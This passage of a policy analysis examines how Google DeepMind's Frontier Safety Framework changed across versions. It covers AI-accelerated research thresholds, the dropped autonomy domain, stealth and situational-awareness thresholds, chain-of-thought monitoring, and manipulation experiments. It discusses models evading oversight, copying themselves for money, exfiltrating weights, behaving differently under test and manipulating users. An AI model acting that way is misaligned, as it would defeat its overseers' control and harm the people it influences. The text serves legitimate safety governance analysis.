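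Pressure to deploy can cause harm even if the model rarely misbehaves. A model that does something seriously harmful in one task out of a million will do so about once every three years if the lab runs 1,000 tasks a day. If the lab finds the model so useful that it runs a million tasks a day, the model will do something seriously harmful about once a day. A lab that worries about its competitors may also give the model more access and check its work less often.

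Much of this speed-up can happen before a model reaches customers, so in version 3.0 of the framework Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale use within Google. Version 3.1, which merged this domain with misalignment, refers instead to "high-risk" internal use. Google DeepMind's examples are building security infrastructure and automating AI research. Risk is a better test than scale, because a few copies of a model with access to training code could do more damage than thousands that summarise meetings.

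Version 3.1 no longer refers explicitly to pressure to deploy, but it does mention misalignment, misuse and structural risks. Competition between labs is a typical structural risk, so Google DeepMind may have moved the concern into that category.

### Changes in the thresholds

The domain has always had one threshold for acceleration and another for full automation, but the company has rewritten both.

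| Version | Acceleration | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | The model could significantly accelerate research at a leading lab, for example by making algorithmic progress three times faster, or could help other groups comparably | The model could automate all AI research and development at a fraction of human labour costs |
| 2.0 | People can use or have used the model to accelerate AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The model can do the same at a competitive cost, compared with people who use AI tools |
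| 3.0 and 3.1 | People have used the model to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost |

The change from three times to twice looks like a stricter threshold, but the figures measure different things. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which let a lab achieve more with the same computing power. AI progress as a whole also comes from using more computing power. If each contributes half, and only algorithmic progress becomes three times faster, overall progress speeds up by:

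0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

Under this assumption, the figures in versions 1.0 and 2.0 describe the same acceleration. The company has not said whether it intended this.

The cost condition for full automation became easier to meet after version 1.0. Suppose a team of researchers costs $10 million a year and a model can do all its work for $9 million. The model would probably miss the threshold in version 1.0, which required "a fraction" of the cost, but it would meet the thresholds in later versions.

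Cost matters because labs have little reason to replace researchers with a more expensive system unless it saves time. If a model could do the team's annual work in a month for $30 million, a lab in a close race might pay for it. The model would not meet the automation threshold, although it might well meet the acceleration threshold.

### A doubled rate in calendar time

Suppose that in January 2027 a dangerous capability is six years away at the 2020–2024 rate of progress. A new model then raises the rate to *r* times that level, so the capability arrives in 6/*r* years, or three years if the rate doubles. Governments start building a defence at the same time and need four years to finish it.

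| New rate (*r*) | Years until the capability arrives | Arrival | Defence, ready in January 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | January 2033 | 2 years early |
| 1.3 | 4.6 | August 2031 | 7 months early |
| 1.5 | 4 | January 2031 | Just in time |
| 2 | 3 | January 2030 | 1 year late |
| 3 | 2 | January 2029 | 2 years late |

If a dangerous capability is six years away and the safeguards against it will take four years to develop, the safeguards will be ready two years early. If an AI model then doubles the pace of AI research, the capability will arrive in three years, one year before the safeguards, unless work on them speeds up too. The model that sped up the research may have no dangerous capabilities itself.

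Version 2.0 gave readers an example figure to compare with such estimates. An acceleration to 1.5 times the old rate was below that figure, and an acceleration to three times was above it. Since version 3.0, the company could call 1.5 "substantial" or not, and an outsider would have no basis for objecting, even though the safety margin in this example disappears at exactly 1.5. Both earlier figures were only examples, so the company could have departed from them, but it would have had to explain why.

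The baseline also became less clear, because "historical rates" could refer to almost any period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures that seems to coincide with the release in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If those models had raised the rate of progress to 1.5 times its earlier level, an increase of only a third over the 2025 rate would count as a doubling compared with the years before 2024.

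Google DeepMind has not explained why it dropped the number. One possible reason is that AI capability has no natural unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to put models and tests on a single scale, and Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. If the index rises by 20 points a year instead of 10, progress has doubled on that scale. But a scale that gave more weight to improvements at high capability levels could produce a different ratio. A threshold of "twice as fast" is therefore imprecise unless the company also says how it measures progress.

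Anthropic's policy still uses a numerical threshold, which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The increase also has to be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

With a numerical threshold, people can see what they disagree about, but they can still be uncertain whether it has been met. In early November 2026, Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet the threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. In the example above, the defence would be ready seven months early at one end of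 that range and two years late at the other.

### The company's own progress as evidence

For most domains, Google DeepMind has to allow for other people getting a model to do more than its testers could. A small team may spend a few weeks testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks, while thousands of criminals could spend years trying to use it for them after release. The company therefore designs its tests to be cautious.

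Google DeepMind considers AI research different because it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into it than its own researchers do. Those researchers want as much help from the company's models as they can get. If they have tried hard to use the models and their work has barely sped up, outsiders probably can't do much better. Since version 3.0, the framework has therefore let the company judge these critical capability levels partly by its own research progress, as well as by tests.

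Chan and colleagues warn that benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, may not reflect how much research AI automates. The work that AI can't do limits the overall gain. If writing code takes 40 percent of a project's time and a model makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times faster. A coding test could show the tenfold speedup, but the lab's records would show the smaller gain for the whole project.

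Other labs also study themselves in this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much the company's staff used AI agents, how researchers spent their time, and how many experiments they ran. Google DeepMind's main rivals seem to be making a similar effort, which supports part of its argument, because the argument only requires that nobody makes a significantly greater one.

A group's gains may depend on oversight as well as effort. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that humans would keep oversight of AI self-improvement. Reviewing a model's work takes time, so a group that skipped these checks might move faster with the same model and less effort. Google's experience would then make the danger look smaller than it is.

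A group far behind the leading labs might also gain more from such a model than Google does. Google already has many excellent researchers, while a small group that steals or rents a model may get expertise it never had. Version 1.0 of the framework allowed for this by including models that comparably accelerate "other AI research groups". Later versions leave this out, although Google still gives misuse by outsiders as one reason for covering the domain. Google's own progress is good evidence of how fast the leading labs are moving, but much weaker evidence of how much a malicious group could gain.

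It can also be hard to tell whether a lab is advancing faster because of AI or because it bought more chips or hired more people. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant overall acceleration of its AI research, yet the following month Kavukcuoglu called AI self-improvement a major factor in the quality and rapid release of its Gemini 4 models. These statements can both be true if AI replaced other sources of progress or sped up some kinds of work more than others.

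Outsiders would struggle to settle the matter. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Google DeepMind has the same commercial reason for secrecy. It also has an incentive to find that it has not reached a CCL, because reaching one would mean more work before it could release a model.

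The most serious problem is timing. Measurements of progress can reveal an acceleration only after it has begun, and it takes time to distinguish a real change from a few good months. Suppose the company needs a year to confirm that the rate of progress has doubled. During that year, AI advances as much as it would have in two years at the old rate, so the dangerous capability in the earlier example is then only two years away. If governments wait for confirmation before starting their four-year defence, they finish two years too late.

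A gradual acceleration may take even longer to confirm. Epoch AI developed its method for detecting accelerations with funding from Google DeepMind and help from Google DeepMind researchers. Epoch AI notes that its paper focused on a simple case with a single turning point. Real accelerations may be more continuous and require other methods.

The current wording makes the delay worse. In version 2.0, a model reached the acceleration CCL if people could use it to speed up AI progress substantially, even if nobody had done so yet. Since version 3.0, a model reaches the CCL only if people have already used it this way. But the company also wants to review such models before staff use them widely for AI research, so it can't wait to see a model's effect on that research before deciding whether the model needs a review.

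CSET notes that labs often use new models for their own research before releasing them publicly. Since version 3.1 requires a full assessment only before the first external release, a model could begin speeding up AI research months before its assessment is due.

Alert thresholds can provide some warning. In version 3.0, the company said it might base the alert threshold for this domain on its own progress, and version 3.1 allows it to combine test results, expert judgement and other information. If one model made research 1.3 times faster, for instance, the company could prepare for a successor that doubles the speed. This works if acceleration builds up over several models. If the first model to speed up research doubles its pace, the company's earlier progress gives no warning, and it has to rely on tests of what the model can do.

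## Why autonomy was removed and misalignment was added

All four versions of the framework address AI systems that act by themselves, but Google DeepMind's view of the danger has changed. In version 1.0, its concern was that criminals might use such a system. Since version 2.0, it has paid more attention to the possibility that a system might work against the people who run it. Over these versions, it removed the autonomy domain and eventually added misalignment.

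### Autonomy as a misuse risk

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind defined autonomy as the potential misuse of models that can act flexibly and use tools over long periods and in many fields. The domain's only CCL was for a model that could pay for and run more copies of itself.

Google DeepMind expected the risks to be large and hard to predict, because such an adaptable model could do harm in many ways. The model could also expand its activity without being limited by resources. It might be especially hard to stop if well-equipped criminals misused or supported it.

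Some invented numbers show why resources matter. Suppose a copy of a model costs $50 a day to run and earns $60 a day from online work, and starting another copy costs $300. Each copy could pay for a new one every 30 days, so one copy could become 4,096 in about a year. If each copy earned only $45 a day, the group would run out of money unless someone covered the loss. A criminal could keep 1,000 of these copies running for $5,000 a day, the amount they lose. In reality, hosting companies would close accounts and easy work would run out, but the copies could still do a lot of damage before their growth stopped.

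Google DeepMind left misalignment for future work and thought that protecting against systems that act adversarially towards humans might require new tests and controls. The autonomy CCL would have applied both to a model that could spread by itself and to one that a criminal could direct, since both need the same abilities. But the company had designed its safeguards mostly to prevent theft and deliberate misuse, and they would do less against a model that misbehaved inside the company.

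### Two reasons for removing the domain

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind removed autonomy as a misuse risk domain. In a footnote to its table of misuse CCLs, it explained that the new misalignment section covered most of the advanced risk that the autonomy CCL had captured. For misuse, its threat models suggested that a model with these autonomy capabilities would need no heightened deployment mitigations and that security at RAND's level 2 would be adequate. Google DeepMind did not mention the removal when it announced the new version.

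The argument about deployment mitigations is a good reason to remove a CCL, because a safety case for autonomy would have served no purpose if autonomy required no extra safeguards. The security argument is weaker, because Google DeepMind recommended the same security level for CBRN and cyber as for autonomy, and kept both domains.

The company has not published the threat models behind the footnote. One possible argument for its conclusion is that people who use Gemini through Google's products never receive the weights. A model can't run copies of itself on a criminal's servers unless someone steals the weights, the model gets them out itself, or the company releases them. If a customer misuses the model on Google's servers, Google can close the account. Safeguards on customer use would therefore do little against this threat, while protecting the weights would do a lot.

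If this is the company's argument, it depends on good security. The company did not revisit autonomy when it raised its recommended security level for the misuse domains to 2+ in version 3.1, so it is unclear whether it would still consider level 2 adequate for a model that could sustain copies of itself.

The footnote also doesn't mention likelihood, although Phuong had described self-proliferation as one of the less likely threat models seven months earlier.

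### Risks the new section did not cover

The thresholds in the new section measure different abilities from the old one. Consider two invented models:

- Model A can find paid work, rent servers and keep copies of itself running, but it can't hide anything from the people supervising it.
- Model B understands how people supervise it and can get around basic oversight, but it can't earn money or manage servers.

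Model A would have reached the autonomy CCL in version 1.0 but reaches neither deceptive alignment threshold in version 2.0. For Model B, it is the other way round.

Model A poses little danger in a company that supervises it well, which supports Google DeepMind's decision. It is more dangerous if it is stolen by someone who wants it to spread, because it no longer has to evade supervision. This scenario had worried the company in version 1.0. Google DeepMind wrote only that the new section covered "most" of the advanced risk, and it relied on ordinary safeguards for misuse.

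Other domains cover some of what remains. The cyber domain applies if the thief uses the copies for serious cyberattacks, and since version 3.0 another domain has covered large-scale manipulation. Fraud and unforeseen harms are less likely to be covered. Autonomy had been the closest thing in the framework to a catch-all, since the company justified it partly by risks that were difficult to predict. A catch-all fits poorly with a rule that derives thresholds from foreseeable paths to harm, so the company may also have preferred narrower domains for this reason.

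Even if autonomy needs no special safeguards, it would be useful to know when a model can sustain copies of itself, because this ability would make a theft of the weights harder to reverse and a misaligned model harder to shut down. Google DeepMind could have kept an autonomy threshold as a warning sign without requiring a safety case. It could now use a TCL for this, but has not done so.

### Preparing for deceptive alignment

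Researchers often use "deceptive alignment" for a model that pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind used the term more broadly, for any case where an AI system purposely undermines human control. This excludes accidents that weaken human control, such as an AI agent deleting a security log that it mistook for an old file.

Google DeepMind expressed no opinion on how likely deceptive alignment was, but said it wanted to prepare for the possibility. In its announcement, it also said it didn't know how likely the necessary capabilities were to arise. These uncertainties are separate, because a model could have the capabilities without ever using them against people.

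Google DeepMind had chosen the misuse domains by likelihood, but it added deceptive alignment for a different reason. It put this risk in a separate section, which it called exploratory.

Preparing for a risk of unknown likelihood can be sensible if preparation takes a long time and being late would do serious harm. Google DeepMind expected that its first safeguard, an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, would not remain sufficient in the long term, and it was still researching what should come next. If it had waited for evidence that a model was working against its developers, it might have had to start this research when it already needed the results.

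The company also considered this a problem for the whole industry, since every AI system with critical capabilities would need safeguards. A lab that supervises its own models perfectly can still suffer if another lab loses control of a model.

Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) expressed less concern. Its reporter wrote that deceptive models sound scary but are "nothing to lose sleep over", and that AI was advancing slowly enough for the industry to adapt. As evidence, he noted that some experts had predicted a catastrophe by then and none had happened. This is weak evidence, because models that can't get around oversight reveal little about what more capable ones would do. But if progress is slow enough, a company can watch for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as they appear, which is roughly what Google DeepMind proposed.

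The technology had also changed since version 1.0. Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, told Semafor that safety tests and safeguards had to evolve because people would delegate more activities to AI agents. Helen King, the company's senior director of responsibility, said new reasoning models may give more insight into how they reach an answer, and compared this to an exam in which students have to explain their thinking. Reading a model's reasoning was a more promising safeguard in early 2025 than a year earlier, when there were fewer reasoning models.

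### Instrumental reasoning, situational awareness and stealth

Instrumental reasoning means working out which steps would help to achieve a goal. Most of it is harmless. A model that checks whether a file exists before trying to edit it is reasoning instrumentally. Google DeepMind is concerned about two abilities that such reasoning can produce:

- **Situational awareness** is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running, for example which tools it has and who checks its work.
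- **Stealth** is the ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms.

The combination of the two abilities matters more than either alone. A model that detects supervision but can't avoid it will probably get caught, and one that could avoid supervision will rarely recognize an opportunity to do so if it has little situational awareness.

Version 2.0 had two CCLs for these abilities. A model reached Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 if it had enough of both abilities that, without additional mitigations, the company could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reached Level 2 if the company could not detect or rule this out even while monitoring the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning.

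The phrase "cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on the company: a model counts as reaching Level 1 unless the company has evidence that it could not undermine human control. A model can therefore reach Level 1 either because it is very capable or because the available tests are too easy to show its limits. This loose threshold is cautious, but it leaves much to the company's judgement, because people disagree about how much evidence it takes to rule something out.

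Google DeepMind researchers later tested several frontier models for both abilities and reported that none showed concerning levels of either (*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, 2025).

### Why the thresholds measure abilities

The danger is that training might give a model a tendency to undermine human control. Google DeepMind nevertheless based its thresholds on what a model can do. Tendencies are much harder to test than capabilities, as Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023.

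A simple formula shows how a company can work around this problem:

risk = *a* × *m* × *f*

Here *a* is the probability that the model is able to undermine human control, *m* is the probability that an able model tries, and *f* is the probability that the safeguards fail when it tries. If *a* is close to zero, the risk is low whatever the model's motives are. If the model is clearly able, *a* is 1 and the risk depends on *m* and *f*. The table assumes that *f* is 5 percent.

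| Model | Able (*a*) | Tries (*m*) | Safeguards fail (*f*) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unable, motives assumed to be bad | 0.1% | 100% | 5% | 0.005% |
| Able, motives assumed to be bad | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Able, motives probably good | 100% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |

The estimate of the capable model's motives changes the result by a factor of 100. A company that can't make this estimate can assume the worst and rely on the other two numbers.

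Under the safety cases Google DeepMind described in version 2.0, a developer would have to argue that the risk was low enough "even if the model were trying" to undermine human control. For a model below Level 1, the developer would argue that the model is incapable of doing so, and for a model above it, that monitoring would catch the attempt. Google DeepMind could therefore set thresholds without taking a position on how likely a model is to have bad motives.

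A disadvantage of this approach is that situational awareness also makes a model more useful. A programming assistant, for example, makes fewer mistakes if it understands the system it is working on. As companies build better agents, the agents will probably come closer to the threshold even if they are perfectly loyal. Once every new model reaches it, the threshold no longer helps distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, and the company has to rely on its safeguards or find better evidence about motives.

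### From an exploratory section to an illustrative one

Flynn and colleagues wrote in their announcement of version 3.0 that the company had expanded the framework to address misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Press coverage included Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

The section on misalignment became weaker in version 3.0. Google DeepMind renamed the risk from deceptive alignment to misalignment and called the section "illustrative only". It kept both instrumental reasoning levels but did not connect them to any criteria for accepting the risk. It had called automated monitoring an effective mitigation at Level 1 in version 2.0, but now called monitoring "one possible mitigation". It also dropped the recommendation that developers write safety cases for this risk.

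Google DeepMind explained the illustrative status by saying its approach to misalignment was at an early stage. This is a fair reason to avoid detailed rules, although harmful manipulation was also exploratory in version 3.0 and still received a regular CCL.

The expansion that Flynn and colleagues described was mostly in the machine learning research domain. The company extended safety case reviews to internal use and added a model's tendency towards misalignment to the factors a safety case in this domain could cover. Version 3.0 therefore firmly required a review for misalignment only if a model had also reached a CCL for AI research. Model B, which can get around basic oversight, would not have faced this review if it was mediocre at AI research.

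### The Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind turned Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 into the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, which it describes as a baseline level of capability above which misalignment risks may begin to arise. The table compares how the last three versions address this concern.

| | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the risk | Deceptive alignment | Misalignment | Machine learning research and misalignment |
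| Lower threshold | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | The same, as an illustration | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL |
| Higher threshold | Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 | The same, as an illustration | None for stealth; two CCLs for AI research |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Effective mitigation at the lower threshold | One possible mitigation | Possible extra safeguard if the risk is otherwise unacceptable |
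| Before release | Safety case, as a planned approach | No criteria | The company has to accept the remaining risk |

Once a model reaches the TCL, the company periodically assesses the remaining risk from misalignment. The assessment may consider what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and how good the company's defences are. It must also cover high-risk uses within Google. If the company decides such a use is too risky without additional safeguards, it "will" apply them. In version 3.0, the company wrote only that monitoring "may" be applied.

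The company must accept the remaining risk before it releases the model outside Google or puts it to high-risk use internally. It can develop the model further without doing so. It can accept the risk if safeguards have made the risk of significant harm acceptable, or if it concludes that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would create a material risk of such harm. It must also consider its security adequate, but it recommends no particular security level.

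The second option lets the company take the model's motives into account, so it no longer has to assume that *m* in the formula above is 100 percent. That assumption treats a loyal model and a hostile one the same way, so dropping it is reasonable if the company has good evidence about how the model behaves. But this evidence is least reliable for models that reach this TCL. A model with high situational awareness may recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence than the same behaviour from a less capable model. Evidence from ordinary use or from the model's internals would strengthen the company's argument, because it is less likely to reflect a performance for the testers.

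*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the analysis by a GovAI team member, calls this TCL's definition vague and says it is unclear which tests the company would use to decide whether a model has reached it. The analysis also describes this TCL as arguably the most important one to get right.

The change also lowered the threshold's official severity from severe to significant harm, although its wording barely changed. The company hasn't explained why the same abilities now belong in a lower category. It may have concluded that a model at this level could cause trouble, but not a catastrophe unless it was also good enough at AI research.

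### The disappearance of Level 2

Google DeepMind did not mention the removal of Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 in the change log of version 3.1. It wrote only that it had incorporated misalignment into a combined domain.

There are reasonable arguments for dropping Level 2. The company had never attached a safeguard to it, describing the safeguards as future work in both earlier versions. Whether monitoring is sufficient also depends on the quality of the monitor, which can change while the model stays the same. If a monitor detects 60 percent of a model's attempts to get around oversight and an improved monitor detects 99 percent, the same model might reach Level 2 under the old monitor but not under the new one. Regularly assessing the model and safeguards together may handle this better than a fixed threshold for the model.

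But with Level 2, the company had publicly warned that monitoring would stop being enough at a specified point, and that it did not yet know what to do then. Under version 3.1, a model's stealth can increase from barely passing the TCL to defeating the company's monitoring without reaching another published threshold. The company might still notice this in its periodic assessments and refuse to release the model. But only a CCL requires a safety case, so the company would not have to write one unless the model had also reached a CCL for AI research or misuse.

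### The merger with machine learning research

Google DeepMind describes the combined domain as tiered. Misalignment risks may begin at the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. At the two CCLs for AI research, misalignment, misuse and structural risks may together reach a severe scale.

The company has not explained the merger directly. Its best explanation is the earlier warning by Flynn and colleagues that models built into AI development might act without direction. The short note the company added to Flynn and colleagues' announcement in April 2026 covers the new TCLs but not the merger.

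Rijo lists the merger as one of three substantive changes in version 3.1. The GovAI analysis suggests that the company merged the domains "presumably because the two risks have similar threat models and require similar mitigations".

The part about mitigations fits the framework well, since version 3.0 already listed alignment training, auditing, monitoring and limits on what a model can do as safeguards for AI research. All of these also guard against a misaligned model. With two separate domains, Google DeepMind would have had to assess many of the same safeguards twice.

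The threat models overlap less. A model could undermine human control while doing work unrelated to AI research, such as building security infrastructure. It might be good enough at this work to weaken the company's defences but unable to speed up AI progress substantially. If it were also stealthy, it could pose a severe risk while reaching only the TCL.

Conversely, someone who stole a perfectly obedient model could use it to develop more powerful AI, which would be a severe risk without any misalignment.

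The merger also affects security. Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind has noted that protecting the weights also reduces the risk that a model copies itself out of the company, which is close to the self-proliferation its researchers studied before version 1.0. But the company reserves its two highest security levels for the CCLs on AI research and recommends none for the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. Yet a stealthy model may be more likely to get its weights out than one that is only good at research.

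In practice, Google still analyses the two risks separately. Its report on Gemini 4 Argon gives one overall assessment for the risks of AI research and another for loss of control. The report also covers the model's alignment, including whether it cheats or oversteps its instructions. Google can therefore examine a stealthy model's behaviour in detail even when the model is far from the CCLs for AI research, but the framework sets no CCL for what Google might find.

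## Why harmful manipulation was added in 2025

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the framework in version 3.0, in September 2025. Flynn and colleagues gave only a brief reason, which was that the new CCL put into practice the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people. They did not explain why the harm could be severe, or why the company acted in 2025 when it had already tested Gemini 1.0 for persuasion and then left the subject out of two earlier versions. Regulation may also have played a part. Google had recently signed a European code of practice that names harmful manipulation as a risk developers must assess.

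### What the threshold requires

A model has to meet several conditions to reach the CCL. Google DeepMind does not define the terms in the framework, so these explanations give their most natural meaning:

- Systematic and substantial change: the model can influence people reliably and by more than a little. A chatbot that once talks a user into a bad investment does not meet this condition.
- Beliefs and behaviour: people also act on what they have come to believe. Someone may start to doubt a vaccine during a conversation and still get vaccinated.
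- Identified high-stakes contexts: the influence concerns a subject that the company has singled out as important, such as health or politics. The framework does not list these subjects.
- Interactions with the model: people change their minds or behaviour while using the model.
- Additional expected harm at severe scale: the changes add severe harm compared with a world without generative AI.

The condition about interactions narrows the domain considerably. A government could use a model to write a million fake social media comments, but the people who read them would never talk to the model. The CCL does not clearly cover this kind of propaganda.

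The word "substantially" may narrow it further. If a model talks to 10 million voters and changes the vote of 1 percent of them, it moves 100,000 votes. That could decide a close election, even though the model has hardly any effect on the average voter. The framework does not specify whether "substantially" refers to the effect on the election or on the average voter.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

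Google DeepMind was already researching manipulation before version 1.0. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, April 2024) divided persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken a person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception is manipulation that creates false beliefs.

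The paper also distinguishes two kinds of harm from persuasion. Process harm comes from the method. Manipulation causes it by bypassing a person's judgement, even if the person ends up no worse off. Outcome harm comes from the result. Rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still cause outcome harm. For instance, someone might follow good advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

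El-Sayed and colleagues then collected the mechanisms by which a model can persuade people, using existing literature and workshops with academics. They grouped them under six headings:

| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | The model flatters the user or claims to share their interests |
| Anthropomorphism | The model talks as if it had feelings |
| Personalisation | The model adapts its arguments to the user's views or personality |
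| Deception and lack of transparency | The model claims expertise it does not have |
| Manipulative strategies | The model frightens the user or makes them doubt their own perception |
| Alteration of the choice environment | The model shows only the evidence that favours one option |

Some of these mechanisms are harmless in themselves. A model with access to a user's history of burnout can give them better reasons to take a break from work. But it can also use information about an anxious person to frighten them more effectively.

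The paper gives three reasons why generative AI changes the risk. A model can adjust its strategy to each reply and influence someone in small steps over a long period, and people have too many conversations with it for anyone to review them all.

This research supports part of the case for the CCL. It explains how a model could manipulate someone, but not how that could lead to severe harm. Its map of harms includes political and sociocultural ones, but many of its examples concern individuals, such as a person who harms themselves after an AI convinces them that they have no friends.

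The CCL also depends on outcomes, since a model reaches it only by changing people's beliefs and behaviour and adding severe expected harm. El-Sayed and colleagues had chosen to focus on process harm instead, partly because outcomes depend so much on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. People also agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than they do about which outcomes are harmful.

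### Experiments with 10,101 people

The company's largest published study of the subject, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), measured both manipulative methods and their results. It tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, one for each combination of three topics and three countries. The participants were 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

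Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments, and the others discussed the subject with the model for at least five exchanges. The researchers had given the model a hidden goal of moving the person towards a particular position. In one version, they told it to use specific manipulative tactics ("explicit steering"). In the other, they gave it the goal without any tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation ("non-explicit steering").

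Afterwards, the participants gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it:

| Subject | Opinion | Action without money | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a national policy | Sign a petition | Donate some of a bonus to a civic group |
| Finance | How to divide an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund | Talk to a financial adviser | Invest some of an extra bonus |
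| Health | Which of two food supplements is better | Talk to a health adviser | Give up some of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

The researchers had invented the civic groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end. The sums were small; in the US, for example, the bonus in the policy experiment was $3.

The study compares the model with the cards by means of odds ratios. If a share *p* of people change sides after talking to the model and a share *q* do so after reading the cards, then:

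odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

If a third of people change sides after talking to the model and a fifth do so after reading the cards, the odds are 1/2 and 1/4, so the odds ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the model had the same effect as the cards. The cards contain no generative AI, so this comparison resembles the framework's baseline.

#### Differences between subjects

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The table shows where it differed significantly from the cards, with the three countries combined.

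| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief became stronger | More often with both kinds of steering | More often with both, and most often with explicit steering | Less often with non-explicit steering |
| Changed sides | More often with both | More often with both | More often with explicit steering only |
| Acted without money | More often with both | No significant difference | No significant difference |
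| Acted with money | No significant difference | More often with both | No significant difference |

Success in one subject therefore did not predict success in another. Testing the model only in finance would have overestimated its influence in health. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) concludes that this supports testing models separately in each high-stakes setting, as the CCL's wording requires.

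The difference between health and finance may partly reflect the design of the experiments. The cards in the health experiment looked like reviews from ordinary users and were unusually persuasive, which made them harder for the model to outperform. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health, possibly because of its built-in safeguards. Different cards might have narrowed the gap, but the choice of cards would not explain why people took some actions and not others within the same topic.

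Results also differed by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. In the health and policy experiments, Indian participants were more likely to act, even though fewer of them became more convinced of their position. A company that tested only British and American users could therefore misjudge the risk elsewhere.

#### Tactics and results

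Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false promises. They used another language model to label the tactics in transcripts of the policy experiments. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of responses with explicit steering and in 8.8 percent with non-explicit steering, where nobody had told the model to manipulate people.

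More manipulation did not reliably lead to more influence. In most comparisons, the two kinds of steering produced similar changes in belief and behaviour. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in those where it disparaged other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear or guilt when a participant was already resisting.

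The results don't show how much of the model's influence was manipulation. A person who changed their mind may have responded to a good argument, a manipulative tactic or both, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". El-Sayed and colleagues had already written that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". A fitness coach, for example, may cite sound medical evidence and shame a client in the same conversation.

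### Why the threshold is exploratory

Google DeepMind calls the manipulation CCL exploratory because research on manipulation "from a severe risk perspective is nascent", and says it may change the threshold substantially. The main requirement still applies, so a model that reaches the CCL needs a safety case before general release.

In the experiments, the influence lasted for one conversation, and no participant suffered real harm, since researchers cannot ethically cause it. Akbulut and colleagues tested only text and did not study groups, vulnerable people or highly personalised manipulation. They also left out companionship, romance and mental health, where people may trust a chatbot more than in an experiment about investment funds.

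The company plans to fill some of these gaps. King wrote that it was looking for ethical ways to test discussions of deeply held personal beliefs, and would next study audio, video, images and models that can act on their own. Even then, researchers will have to infer severe harm from smaller effects. They can measure how many people give up part of a bonus, but can only estimate what the same influence would do in an election or a financial panic.

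### Slower harm and social defences

The framework gives two arguments against costly protection for the weights of a manipulative model. One is that harm would develop more slowly than in other domains. Someone who steals a model that is good at hacking might attack a hospital within days. With a manipulative model, they would have to attract users, hold many conversations and wait for people to act on their new beliefs, which gives others time to respond.

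The other argument is that society can defend itself. The framework does not list any defences, but platforms can close fake accounts, journalists can expose a campaign, and banks can delay suspicious payments. These defences already exist, whereas a vaccine against a new pathogen would take time to develop.

Slower harm is easier to stop only if people notice it. El-Sayed and colleagues warned that a model could influence someone in steps too small to notice, in conversations that no one else reads. Unlike a public campaign, a private chat may leave no evidence for journalists to find. Manipulation can also weaken people's defences, because users whom a model has led to distrust news and official advice are less likely to believe a warning about that model.

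These objections are strongest for a model that many people use for a long time. The company's own products already have such an audience, but someone who stole the model's weights would have to build one, so the company's argument is more convincing for stolen weights than for its products.

### Whether persuasion suits a threshold

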